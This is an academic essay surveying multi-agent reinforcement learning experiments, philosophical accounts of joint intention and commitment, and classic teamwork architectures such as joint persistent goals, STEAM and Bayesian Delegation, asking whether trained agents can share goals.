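One, two or three simulated predators chased one prey around a square. A predator received a reward of 1 for touching the prey and a penalty of 1 for leaving the square, and the prey won if it lasted 30 seconds. The researchers also varied the predators' acceleration (120, 100 or 80 per cent of the prey's) and whether they rewarded every predator for a catch or only the one that made it.

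Each predator trained its own network over a million hunts and treated the other predators as part of its surroundings. Unlike the MADDPG hunters, it had no centralised critic. It also had no memory, so it chose each move from the current positions and velocities alone.

Predators at least as quick as the prey hardly needed each other, since one of them alone succeeded in 99 per cent of hunts. A single slow predator rarely succeeded, but slow predators did much better in pairs and better still in threes. Some improvement would come from having more hunters even if they ignored each other. Tsutsui and colleagues estimated that part with the formula

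Hₙ = 1 − (1 − H₁)ⁿ

Here H₁ is the success rate of one predator and Hₙ is the rate for n predators hunting independently. If one predator succeeded in 10 per cent of hunts, two would succeed in 19 per cent and three in about 27 per cent. Groups of three improved on the lone predator by much more than the formula predicts, whether they shared the reward or only the catcher received it. Pairs did so only when they shared the reward.

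The pairs that shared the reward had divided the work. Tsutsui and colleagues mapped where each predator and the prey spent their time. When only the catcher earned a reward, both predators' maps closely matched the prey's (correlations of 0.83 and 0.78), because both ran after it. With a shared reward, one predator's map resembled the prey's (0.65), but its partner's did not (0.01). The partner kept to a few places where it could block the prey's escape. In one example with the same starting positions, a pair that shared the reward caught the prey in three seconds, while a pair that didn't share chased it for the full 30 seconds without catching it.

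Groups of three predators did about as well without a shared reward as with one. Predators rewarded only for their own catches still sometimes trapped the prey between another predator and the edge of the square. One of the journal's reviewers doubted that "collaboration" was the right word for hunts without a shared reward. Tsutsui and colleagues replied that such hunts might be a more limited form of cooperation, like that of groupers and giant moray eels, which hunt together but don't share their prey.

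The predators also coped with unfamiliar prey. Ten men steered the prey with a joystick, for 50 hunts in each condition, and larger groups of predators again caught it more often. The men were easier to catch than the trained prey had been. A lone predator sometimes behaved oddly against them, such as by staying in one place, but groups rarely did. However, the predators still had the partners they had trained with, so the test doesn't show that they could work with a new partner.

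Finally, the researchers programmed a pair of predators by hand. One of them could only chase the prey or go to one of two fixed spots and wait, and it chose between these rules by comparing distances. This pair hunted much as the trained pair did, though it is hard to find a joint intention in a program that simple. Dividing roles efficiently is therefore not enough to establish a joint intention. The trained networks may still be more complex than the program, because very different processes can produce the same hunt.

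### What a network holds about its partner

The reviewers similarly pointed out that training could have built an implicit model of the predators' partners into the networks' weights, even though Tsutsui and colleagues had not given the predators an explicit one. One reviewer suggested looking for such a model with a linear probe. Another noted that Q-values already reflect how competent the other agents are, presumably because blocking an escape route is worth more when the partner is good at chasing.

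In their draft, Tsutsui and colleagues listed sharing intentions among the kinds of high-level cognition that collaborative hunting doesn't need. In response to the reviews, they narrowed this to "aspects of theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. The published paper shows that agents can learn to divide the work of a hunt without a built-in model of their partners, but it does not establish what they learn about each other.

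The paper does contain a hint that the predators learn something. When they shared the reward, their internal activity varied with each predator's distance from the prey, although no predator received its partner's distance directly as an input. This is only a correlation. After a reviewer pointed out that nobody had altered the activity to see whether the hunting changed, the researchers agreed to describe the two as "related".

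Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) had already used a linear probe on a different task in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* They trained three agents with MADDPG to cover three landmarks, one agent to each, and used the probe to predict from one agent's internal activity which landmark each of the others would end up covering. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probe was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time when it used the first hidden layer, and it beat guessing from the first step. It was less accurate with the agent's raw observations, and no better than chance with the agent's actions.

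The network computes its internal activity from those same observations, so it must have reworked them into a form that makes the partners' destinations easier to read. Matiisen and colleagues conclude that the agents model each other's intentions in a rudimentary way. But the network may only be registering which landmark each partner is closest to. The experiment also doesn't show that the agents use this information, and even if they do, the lucky hunters could also forecast where a partner would go.

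Matiisen and colleagues had to change the training before the probe's results could be informative. After ordinary MADDPG training, each agent had a usual landmark, and in one run an agent took the same landmark in 99 per cent of the episodes in which the team covered all three. A probe could do well there by always giving the same answer. The researchers then put this agent with two scripted agents that each went to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks in 78 per cent of episodes when the free one was the agent's usual landmark, but in only 5 or 2 per cent when it was one of the other two. The agent had learned to go to its usual landmark and hardly took account of where its partners were going.

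Shuffling the agents' order at the start of every training episode fixed much of this, because an agent could no longer rely on a particular partner going to a particular place. Agents then succeeded about as often with scripted partners as with trained ones. So whether a network learns to keep track of its partners depends partly on whether it can succeed in training without doing so.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, provide stronger evidence, because they interfered with the networks. They compared trained agents with mice. Two mice on either side of a transparent divider got water only if each poked its nose into a port within a short time of the other, which the researchers reduced from 3 seconds to 0.75. About three-quarters of the pairs learned to beat chance. Their success fell when an opaque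 divider hid the partner. It also fell when the researchers silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region, for one second before a poke, but not when they silenced it after a poke.

The artificial version used pairs of agents with recurrent memory, each training its own network. A coordinated poke earned a reward of 4, a poke without the partner brought a penalty of 0.5, and every step brought a penalty of 0.1. Agents learned to pause or even back away from their port when they were well ahead of their partner. Those that did this more tended to cooperate better. When the researchers removed the partner from an agent's observations, coordinated pokes dropped sharply.

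Jiang and colleagues describe two kinds of unit in the networks. "Hold" units were most active when an agent was near its port and its partner was still far away, and "proceed" units were most active when both agents were close to their ports. Deleting the hold units made agents poke too early and miss more often, while deleting the proceed units cut the number of pokes by 73 per cent. Deleting the same number of units at random had little effect.

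This shows that the agents use what they represent about their partners, something the 2018 study could not show. But a hold unit responds to the difference between two distances, which is enough for an agent to time its wait. A driver also waits for a gap in traffic and then goes, without intending anything together with the other drivers. The agents differ from the driver in that each adjusts to the other. Even so, a partner's poke raised an agent's estimate of its future reward only if the agent was within a step or two of its own port, and so about to benefit.

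Jiang and colleagues stress how closely the agents resemble the mice. This resemblance may mean that the agents have more of what makes cooperation social than one might expect, or that mice can do this task with less of it.

### Predators that only gang up

Other trained predators only appear to cooperate, as measuring what they gain from each other shows. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained two predators and two prey on small grids for 200,000 episodes. Some predators learned independently, each from its own reward. Others learned centrally, with the team learning from its summed reward and keeping a single table of values covering every combination of its members' actions. The researchers also varied the agents' speed and stamina. One predator could always make a catch alone.

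The standard for coordination was fairly strict. The two predators had to catch more prey together than what each achieved with a random partner could explain. They also had to catch prey together, or approach it from opposite sides, more often than predators that moved at random did.

On the 5-by-5 grid, trained predators were together at the catch more often than random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of learning method, speed and stamina. But they approached from opposite sides less often in 21, and gained from hunting as a pair in only two. Those two results disappeared when the predators made no random moves. On the 8-by-8 grid, the predators never met the standard. Two predators that each run at the nearest prey would behave much the same way.

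Before measuring coordination in the trained agents, Atif and colleagues wrote down twelve predictions. They report verdicts on eleven, all for the smaller grid. The results supported three, partly supported one, failed to support two and refuted five. These are the ones that bear most directly on teamwork:

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Trained predators coordinate little, whatever the method | Narrowly refuted, but supported when predators made no random moves |
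| Predators coordinate more when they are slower than the prey | Refuted |
| Predators coordinate more when stamina is limited | Refuted |
| Central learners coordinate more than independent ones, but catch prey more slowly | Only the slower catching was supported |
| Central learners coordinate no more than independent ones | Not supported, because they caught prey together less often instead of equally often |
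| With faster prey, central learners coordinate more if they act on the best joint action | Supported |
| Independent learners depend more on their usual partner | Not supported |

Normally, each central learner chose its move by averaging over everything its partner might do. When both predators instead carried out the best combination in the table, they caught fast prey with unlimited stamina in 23.7 steps, down from 40.8. Even these predators did not meet the full standard, because they were together at the catch no more often than random ones. The change didn't help on the larger grid, probably because the team had hardly ever tried the combination it rated best.

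The prediction about slower predators was based on Tsutsui's results, but it failed on a different kind of task. A slow predator in Tsutsui's square rarely caught anything alone, while Atif and colleagues used a task that never required teamwork. Their independent learners also kept their own rewards, and Tsutsui's pairs didn't divide the work under that scheme either. But the central learners learned from a summed reward and still failed to coordinate. Sharing a reward seems to produce real teamwork only when the task is hard to do alone.

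The study also found that a programming detail can look like teamwork. Some agents broke ties between equally good moves by taking the first move on a list, which was a step to the right. Predators that did this tended to move in the same direction, so one predator's moves revealed more about its partner's. They still didn't coordinate by the researchers' standard.

### How little might be enough?

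Tsutsui's pairs and Jiang's agents clearly do more than gang up. Whether they have a joint intention depends on what that requires, and some philosophers require much less than Bratman or Gilbert does.

Downes, Forber and Shepherd (2025), in *Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency*, argue that there is no sharp boundary between human joint action and what other animals do. One of their main examples is wolves. When a pack hunts elk, extra wolves improve its chances only up to a group of four. In larger groups some wolves hang back, which suggests that each joins in when it expects to gain. Bison are far more dangerous, and success in hunting them keeps rising up to eleven wolves. Packs of four or fewer start chasing bison only about half as often as elk. Downes and colleagues think this sensitivity to the rest of the pack suggests at least some elements of joint agency.

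They also draw on work by Stephen Butterfill and Elisabeth Pacherie, who imagine a very simple creature and add abilities to it one at a time. The simplest version can't attribute mental states to anyone, but it can still act jointly in a basic way if it tracks what others are aiming at and if the same things tend to catch everyone's attention. A trained network could plausibly be such a creature, and what Matiisen and colleagues decoded looks like a crude form of this tracking.

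A standard this low risks counting too many cases as joint intention. Downes and colleagues discuss a problem that Gold and Sugden raised, using a game in which two animals want the same food and each can fight or give way. If one fights and the other gives way, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. On many accounts, the animals seem to have a joint intention to bring this outcome about, because each does its part given what the other does. Yet it would be strange to say that the animal that goes hungry is acting together with the one that eats. The problem matters for trained agents because self-play often ends in this kind of equilibrium.

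One solution Downes and colleagues find promising is a scale from "aggregative" to "interactive" group action. A group is more interactive if its members keep track of each other's positions, adapt together as things change, and communicate. Atif's predators would be near the aggregative end. Jiang's agents would be some way towards the interactive end, though they communicate only by where they stand.

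Downes and colleagues set the bar low because they want joint agency to help explain how complex social minds evolved, and it can't do that if only complex social minds can have it. This is a good reason in biology, but we don't need joint intentions to explain how MADDPG came about. Someone about to lift a heavy table with a partner wants to know whether the partner will keep hold of the other end, and learning that the two of them have some degree of joint agency won't help her much.

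A functional reading comes closer to her question. On this reading, a state counts as an intention if it plays the role of one, whatever it is made of. In *From tools to social agents*, Strasser looks for minimal conditions an artificial agent must meet to take part in a joint action. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby accept that even very advanced systems don't meet the conditions philosophers set for people. But they think these conditions are far too demanding, and that some machines have a minimal kind of agency that makes them more than tools.

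Functional readings don't restrict what an agent is made of, but they can still set demanding requirements for what it does. The hold units do part of what an intention does, since they stop an agent from acting before its partner is ready. In Bratman's theory, an intention also resists reconsideration and guides further planning around the shared goal. If a network had a state that did all of this, a functionalist would have to call it an intention. Jiang and colleagues' results don't show such a state, and their task gave the agents little use for one.

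Marco Mattei explains joint action without collective intentions. He appeals instead to each person's capacity to guide the action jointly with others, which consists of representing the others' tasks as well as one's own and having a sense of being jointly committed. Jiang's agents arguably represent each other's tasks to some extent, but nothing in the results suggests that they have a sense of joint commitment.

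*Cooperation*, a paper on shared agency, argues that people who fill different roles in a structured organisation can cooperate without sharing an intention. If that is right, Tsutsui's predators may be cooperating without a joint intention, each in a role that training has given it, rather than just happening to get in the way of each other's prey.

### Can a machine be party to a commitment?

On Gilbert's view, people enter a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to do so, and the commitment gives each party standing to rebuke the other. Skill at coordinating, however great, therefore doesn't establish a joint intention. Even if Tsutsui's predators caught every prey, that would not give them obligations to each other.

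Michael and Salice (2016), in *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction*, discuss the "But robots can't commit!" objection. Being committed means resisting tempting alternatives, and it is unclear how a robot could resist the option its program ranks highest. Engineers could program it to value keeping its commitments, but then it might seem to keep them only because of its program.

The second part of this objection seems to prove too much. Someone brought up to keep her promises can still keep one *because* she made it. The condition that matters is that having made a commitment changes what she does later, when a better option appears. A machine could meet that condition, but being answerable is harder. When Marta rebukes José for stopping on the way to the bank, he can see that he has let her down and do something about it. Rebuking one of Tsutsui's predators would have no effect,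 because it receives no input that could carry a rebuke.

Michael and Salice leave open whether robots can, strictly speaking, make commitments. They focus instead on the *sense* of commitment, which a person has when her belief that someone expects her to do something motivates her to do it. This feeling can arise without any agreement. For example, if Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room and his dog bounds over, Sam may feel that he ought to play fetch.

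The sense of commitment between a person and a robot can take four forms. The person can feel committed to the robot, or feel that the robot is committed to her. The robot can be motivated by the expectations it detects in her, or can expect her to do her part. The first two depend on human psychology, and a robot could produce them just by behaving suitably. In *Feeling committed to a robot*, Powell and Michael (2019) suggest that people who feel committed may be more patient when a robot works badly, stay alert when it works so well that the job becomes boring, and put more effort into teaching it.

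None of this would show that the robot was committed to anything. In one of Michael and Salice's examples, Frank relies on his phone for the address of a party and gets angry when the battery dies, as if the phone had betrayed him. In *Joint commitments and group identification*, Salice and Michael (2017) see a further difficulty. Joint commitments involve a group, so people would have to identify with the robot as a fellow member.

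Experiments could test whether a trained agent responds to its partner's expectations. Jiang's agents respond to where the partner is, so researchers could keep the partner's position the same, vary what earlier rounds had led the partner to expect, and see whether the agent behaves differently. That would test for something like a sense of commitment, though not for an obligation.

One could argue that this looser sense is enough, because the strict one excludes many people. *The Sense of Commitment* describes a study in which children aged five to ten heard a story about Peter, who decides not to go swimming, leaving Fiona alone at the pool. Only the oldest group, who were nine and a half on average, thought Peter had behaved worse if the two had agreed to meet. Younger children still act differently after making an agreement, as the three-year-olds who waited for their partners did, whereas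 the trained agents had no way of making one.

Commitment may not need language, however. Khan (2024), in *Commitment*, argues that it made group hunting stable among early humans as early as two million years ago, before anyone could make a promise. Part of the evidence is that groups punish those who signal that they will take part and then don't. Researchers could look for the same pattern in trained agents. Finding it would not settle Gilbert's question of whether the defector had wronged anyone, since agents might learn to penalise defectors only because doing so raises their own reward.

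### Applying the four tests

Most of these experiments did not test whether agents converge on one goal among several. Tsutsui's predators had one prey, and each of Jiang's agents had one port to reach at a time. Matiisen's agents, however, had to divide the landmarks among themselves. In the run described above they did so in 48 per cent of episodes, largely out of habit, and the habit failed when the partners changed. Trained agents can therefore converge on a goal with the partners they trained with, as the two hunters in the matching game do, but they often fail with new ones. The hunting experiments with several stags suggest that they can have trouble even with familiar partners.

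Persistence remains untested in these teams. Tsutsui's predators mostly kept their roles from one hunt to the next, but they had no incentive to leave. Jiang's agents waited for their partners, but poking alone would have brought a penalty of 0.5, so waiting was the better option.

One mouse experiment comes closer to a real test. Jiang and colleagues changed the rules so that one mouse got water whenever it poked, while its partner still got water only when both poked together. Coordination fell to chance. The researchers ran this experiment to rule out that the second mouse was just copying the first, but it also resembles the experiments in which one child or chimpanzee got its reward early. The mouse that no longer needed its partner apparently didn't wait for it, much as the chimpanzees took their reward and left.

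The same experiment would be easy to run with artificial agents, and the reward largely determines what they should learn. An agent that gets its reward of 4 by poking alone and loses 0.1 on every step has no reason to wait. If it also received its partner's reward, waiting would often increase its total. A more informative version would change the rewards after training and let the agents keep learning. Any agent trained to wait would continue waiting at first because its policy would not yet have changed, so researchers would need to see whether it waited less as it learned that waiting no longer increased its reward.

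The trained teams do best at adjusting to each other. Jiang's agents slow down for a partner who is behind, and deleting the hold units shows that this depends on what they represent about that partner. Tsutsui's blockers do a job that is useful only because another agent is chasing. Atif's predators mostly don't adjust to each other, so whether trained agents do this depends on the task. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would help a partner in difficulty when helping didn't also raise its own expected reward.

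These agents show no sign of obligation, but the tasks gave them no way to show any, such as announcing that they were giving up or objecting when a partner left. Researchers could add such signals and see whether agents learn to use them. Bratman would not see the lack of obligation as a serious problem, because he thinks people can share an intention without owing each other anything. He would care more about whether the agents keep to the goal when something better turns up. For Gilbert, however well the agents hunt, they have no joint commitment if they have never expressed readiness for one to each other.

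## What has to be added for artificial agents to commit together?

Decades before anyone trained predators with deep reinforcement learning, computer scientists designed agents that tell each other they are ready to act together, and wrote the commitment into them by hand. Later researchers had agents infer a shared plan from their partners' movements, or learn a shared goal during training. Others kept the agents the same and changed how much an agent loses by letting a partner down. These additions differ in what each agent stores about the shared goal, how the agents come to store the same thing, and what allows them to drop the goal.

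### Commitment written in logic

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, imagine two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B knows how to get home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and each knows this about the other. These intentions aren't enough for a convoy. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can't go on trying to lead B there, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Similarly, B might recognise a street and pull over to enjoy the scenery.

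The mere possibility of such discoveries also causes trouble. If B stops because his car has a problem, A may drive on, concluding that B now knows the way. B can foresee this, so he may be afraid to stop.

Levesque and colleagues call the solution a *joint persistent goal*. Two agents have such a goal to bring about p, for a reason q, if three conditions hold.

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true. (Each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.)
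2. They mutually believe that each wants p to become true eventually.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q no longer holds, they continue to mutually believe that each has p as at least a *weak goal*.

An agent has p as a weak goal if it wants to achieve p and doesn't believe p is true yet. It also has p as a weak goal if it has found out that p is true or impossible and wants both agents to know. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* adds the case where the agent has found out that p is irrelevant because q is false.

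The third condition has to be this weak because partners can learn different things. If it required both agents to pursue p until they mutually believed it was impossible, an agent that privately discovered p was impossible would have to keep pursuing it. Under the weaker condition, that agent may stop pursuing p but must then let its partner know. Levesque and colleagues prove that this commitment to inform the partner lasts until both know the status of p.

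In the convoy, B now has to signal before he turns off for home. If he turns off without signalling, A will keep assuming that B is following him. The requirement to signal follows from the definition, so neither driver needs a special rule.

A *joint intention*, in this theory, is a joint persistent goal to perform an action while both agents mutually believe that they are performing it. This definition explains why people say "ready" before lifting a piano and "uh-huh" while somebody gives them directions. It also explains some helping, because an agent that has done its part but sees its partner struggling will want to do its part again if finishing requires it.

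Such an agent will sometimes waste effort on a goal that its partner already knows to be hopeless. Levesque and colleagues accept this because the partner is committed to telling the agent, and because a team whose members quit at the first doubt would break up. Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe a similar tradeoff in *Teamwork*, in which agents accept some overhead in return for sharing the load in a way that survives certain failures and misunderstandings.

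The definition makes agents persistent, perhaps too persistent. A better option doesn't release them from their commitment, so a hunter with a joint persistent goal to catch the ridge stag has to ignore a fatter one that passes by. Levesque and colleagues call the individual version of this commitment "fanatical". Designers can soften it through q, for example by making the goal depend on an expiry date, but they have to think of the exception beforehand.

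Like Gilbert's, the theory requires notice, but it doesn't require the partner's consent. An agent that believes the goal is impossible stops pursuing it, whatever its partner thinks. The definition also doesn't give anyone grounds for complaint, because it describes the goals that committed agents have. If B drives off without signalling, the theory implies only that he wasn't committed in this sense.

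It also doesn't explain how the hunters pick a stag. And it assumes that they can always reach mutual belief eventually, and that neither is suspicious of the other. If one of them doubts the other's goals, or believes that the other doubts his, they have no joint commitment.

### Helicopters that abandoned their teammates

Tambe tried to turn this theory into working software. He had built simulated pilots that flew a company of up to eight attack helicopters in a military training simulator. At first he wrote a separate coordination rule for each situation. For example, one rule required a scout to report back after inspecting the battle position.

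In exercises in 1995 and 1996, the pilots failed in ways Tambe hadn't anticipated. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside while the others waited indefinitely for its report. One pilot processed its orders early and set off without the rest. Another destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a detour around a threat that no longer existed. Tambe could add a rule for each failure, but only after it had happened.

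His replacement, STEAM, gives every pilot the same general rules for teamwork. Each pilot's program labels certain activities, such as engaging the enemy, as the team's, and keeps its own record of what the team mutually believes. To start a team activity, the leader broadcasts a request and repeats it if the others don't confirm in time. Nobody begins until everyone has confirmed.

To end a team activity, a pilot has to tell the others. If it spots tanks on the route, it broadcasts that the flight plan is off instead of swerving away by itself, and adds the tanks' position and direction so the others can avoid them. Under the same rule, the commander would have had to announce that the engagement was over before flying home.

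A scout that has crashed can't announce anything, so STEAM also lets designers specify how an activity depends on its members' roles. For example, waiting for a scout's report requires both a scout and somebody to wait. If the scout crashes, the others infer that the activity can't succeed and look for a replacement with the right abilities and no critical duties elsewhere. If they find none, the company returns home.

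In test runs, STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures, and its teams took part in about ten military exercises. Tambe reused all 283 teamwork rules without changes for teams of up to 16 transport and escort helicopters. A simulated football team used only 110 of them, partly because its players were bad at recognising teammates' failures, such as a failed pass.

All this reporting can overwhelm a team. STEAM's pilots therefore send a message only when

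τ × C_mt > C_c

Here τ is the probability that teammates don't already know the news, C_mt is the cost of the team's acting at cross purposes, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose a message costs 1. If missing the news about tanks would cost 100, a pilot should report them even if there is only a 2 per cent chance that the others haven't seen them. If the news is that they have passed a landmark, and missing it would cost 5, the pilot should stay quiet unless that chance is above 20 per cent. (STEAM actually uses rough values such as "low" and "high".)

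Tambe compared this team with one that always communicated and one that did so only when the stakes were high. The team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and in the attack missions the simulation could not run in real time with more than six helicopters. The team that communicated only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way to the battle position. But a team that communicates little can look well coordinated as long as nothing unexpected happens. In one transport mission, this same team managed with only one or two messages until Tambe changed the scenario so that the transports arrived late.

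STEAM doesn't fully solve the problem of mutual belief, because over an unreliable radio any confirmation may get lost, and so may the confirmation of that confirmation. Its method of choosing a goal is also crude, since the leader decides and a subordinate that initially disagrees goes along with it.

*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) offers a less centralised theory called SharedPlans, from which Tambe also borrowed. Collaborators mutually believe in a recipe for what they are doing, which may be incomplete, and each intends that the group perform the action and that the others succeed in their parts. The theory doesn't require a joint mental state. In one example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes the lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but she has to make sure that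 they won't need the same pan at the same time.

SharedPlans is close to Bratman's account, and Grosz and Kraus say that it has the features he requires. Communication takes more reasoning in SharedPlans than in the theory of joint persistent goals, where the commitment directly requires an agent to report that a step is finished. In SharedPlans, as Tambe points out, an agent has to work out that the team can't start the next step until everyone knows this one is over.

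### Working out what "we" would do

Agents that can't talk may still be able to work out a common plan. In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) modelled this for two players on a grid. Each player tried to reach a square of its own colour, worth 10 points, and every attempted move cost 1. The round ended when either player arrived, so both could earn points only by arriving on the same turn.

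In the model's cooperative mode, each player imagines a group agent controlling both of them and carries out its own part of the plan, as in the later Imagined We model. The group agent maximises

U_G = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

Here U₁ and U₂ are the two players' points and w is the weight on the first player.

This works well if there is one best plan. Suppose instead that the players can circle an obstacle clockwise or anticlockwise, and either direction works as long as both choose the same one. The group agent gives each plan a probability of one half and never plans for the players to go in different directions. But when each player extracts its own part, it gets only "clockwise with probability one half", so the players go different ways half the time.

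Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add precedent to break the tie. Joint moves that the pair has made before become more attractive to the imagined group agent, so a pair that has once succeeded in going clockwise tends to do so again. A second kind of precedent changes w. In one game, one player had to walk round the other and earned 7 points, while the other earned 9. If the first player went round last time, the model infers that the group gives this player less weight and predicts the same outcome again. A player who gets the 9 points once by refusing to go round can therefore keep getting them in later rounds.

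The players can also compete. After each round, the model estimates whether the other player has been cooperating or competing, and can then do the same. Evidence that a partner has stopped cooperating is therefore enough to release a player from the joint plan.

About 50 pairs of people played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model's predictions of how often both players in a pair would reach their goals correlated at 0.96 or 0.97 with the actual results. For a version that could only cooperate, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.91 in the two games where players had no reason to compete, but only 0.30 and −0.03 in the two where they were tempted to. The full model seems to capture something important about how people switch between cooperating and competing. But its prediction for each round used the results of all earlier rounds, and pairs tend to repeat themselves, so simply predicting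 the same result as last time might also have worked well.

*Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to jobs with several parts. Its method, Bayesian Delegation, controls cooks in a small grid kitchen. To make a salad, the cooks have to chop a tomato and a lettuce, put them on a plate and deliver it, all without communicating.

Each cook keeps a probability for every possible division of labour. With two cooks and two tasks there are four, including the two in which both cooks work on the same task. At each step, a cook does three things:

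1. It updates the probabilities by asking how well everyone's moves so far fit each division.
2. It picks the most probable division.
3. It plans its next move. If the cooks are on different tasks, it predicts the other's movements and stays out of the way. If they are on the same task, it imagines a central planner controlling both and carries out its own part.

The starting probabilities favour tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. The cook also infers its own task from its visible moves, as an outside observer would, and ignores what it privately had in mind. This keeps its beliefs close to its partner's, because both use the same evidence.

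The 2020 preprint of the same work, Wang, Wu and colleagues' *Too many cooks*, compares this method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The figures are average step counts, with a limit of 100 steps.

| Cooks | Two cooks | Three cooks | Average with a different kind of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same starting beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
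| Updated, but with no initial preference for quick tasks | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never share a task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Each does whatever it can finish soonest | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation performed best throughout, but with two cooks it was only about two steps faster than cooks that never updated their beliefs. Most of its advantage over the weaker methods apparently came from sensible starting beliefs and from being able to share a task, which was essential in one kitchen where a counter separated the cooks and they had to pass things across it. Inference about partners mattered more with three cooks and in recipes that could be completed in different orders. Cooks that didn't update their beliefs sometimes got stuck, one holding a plate and the other a lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

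Bayesian Delegation was barely better than the version with no initial preference when paired with a different kind of partner. None of these partners were people. In a separate test, 45 people watched short scenes of two cooks and judged what each was doing, and Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the other methods did. This is evidence that it infers what others are doing somewhat as people do, but the test did not measure whether it can cook with them.

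The comparison also leaves out standard learners. Wang and colleagues tried Q-learning and deep Q-learning on whole recipes, but neither succeeded within their computing limits. All five kinds of cook in the table therefore received a ready-made list of tasks.

Agents that rely on inference can also draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose stepping left is better by 1 for a cook fetching the lettuce, and stepping right is better by 1 for a cook fetching the tomato. If both tasks were equally likely beforehand, one step to the left makes the odds e^β to 1 in favor of the lettuce, where β is how reliably the observer expects the cook to choose the better move. The odds are 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, and about 55 to 1 when β is 4, the value Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in their model. If the cook was fetching the tomato and stepped left only to avoid a puddle, an observer that assumes a high β will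 be almost certain of the wrong task.

Levesque and colleagues worried about this mistake. When B stops his car, an agent that reasons only from movements may decide that the convoy is over, while an agent with a joint persistent goal waits for a signal. Later movements can correct the first agent, but they can also lead it to drop the joint plan when nobody has given up the plan. Bayesian Delegation works out the most probable division of tasks again at every step, so the agent has no separate commitment to fall back on.

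It also has the opposite problem. After passing the lettuce across the counter for its partner to chop, a cook doesn't recognise that its own part is finished, so it can't start preparing for the next task.

### Learning a code for the shared goal

In all these systems, the designers list the possible goals. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation via Unsupervised Learning of Joint Intentions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead have the agents learn the goals. The researchers give a team 16 codes that have no meaning at first. At every step, the agent that can see the most others becomes a commander, and those it can see become its team. Any agents left over form further teams in the same way. A high-level policy picks a code based on what the commander observes, and every team member then acts on the code and its own observations.

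Task reward trains both levels. A second training signal gives the codes meaning by increasing the *mutual information* between the code and what happens next:

I(z; o′ | o) = H(z | o) − H(z | o, o′)

Here z is the code, o is what the commander sees now, o′ is what it sees one step later, and H measures uncertainty. Suppose there are two equally likely codes, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the team closes in on the prey under one code and backs off under the other, anyone who sees the result can tell which code was used, so no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. If the team does the same thing under both codes, the mutual information is zero. Training therefore pushes the team to behave recognisably differently under different codes.

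The method is meant for games like the boar hunt, because with a code for "everyone attacks", no agent has to risk charging alone. Liu and colleagues tested it in four StarCraft battles and two hunting games, and it beat all four rival methods in every one. In the hunting games, agents using the rival methods learned never to attack. Teams using the new method also coped when the researchers added or removed up to two of the six hunters.

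One of the rival methods, MAVEN, also uses a shared hidden variable, but for exploration. Its agents keep one value for an extended period, so they try out one joint behaviour properly before moving on to another. MAVEN still failed in the hunting games.

When Liu and colleagues blanked out the codes in their trained teams, success in three StarCraft battles fell to zero, and performance in one hunting game fell to 56 per cent of its normal level. This shows that the agents relied on the codes but not that they needed them, because a network will usually do badly without an input it has learned to use. The comparison with rival methods is better evidence that the agents needed the codes, although those methods also differ in other ways.

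It is less clear that a code is an intention. The commander chooses a code again at every step, so the team keeps the same one only if the commander happens to repeat it. Teams did keep the same code for longer as training went on, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of long-term goals. But a commander that sees much the same situation for ten steps will probably pick the same code ten times. To the followers, a code is more like an order than an agreement, and they have to receive it at every step.

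In the *goal-coordination game*, agents develop a common language for goals they already have. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) puts two agents in a room with six landmarks. There are 6 individual goals, each to get one particular landmark visited, and 15 cooperative goals, each to get two particular landmarks visited, one by each agent. If both agents choose at random from these 21 goals, they choose the same one less than 5 per cent of the time, so they rarely get useful practice at cooperating.

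Before each round, one agent at random becomes the leader. It picks a goal and sends one of 30 messages, which have no meaning at first. The follower then picks its own goal in the light of the message. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message, and each entry estimates the reward that this combination brings:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × average recent reward

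Both agents learn only from their own rewards, and neither sees the other's goal. A message comes to mean "the white and purple landmarks" because agents that treat it that way get more reward.

To test what the agents had learned, the researchers gave both of them the same goal:

| How the agents chose goals in training | Average reward in the test |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.828 |
| Same goal imposed in half the rounds | 0.913 |
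| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |
| Same goal always imposed | 0.917 |

Learned messages therefore worked almost as well as a central authority, but so did imposing the goal in only half of the rounds. Independent agents hardly improved when they were told each other's goals, which suggests that they did worse mainly because so many of their rounds were impossible to complete.

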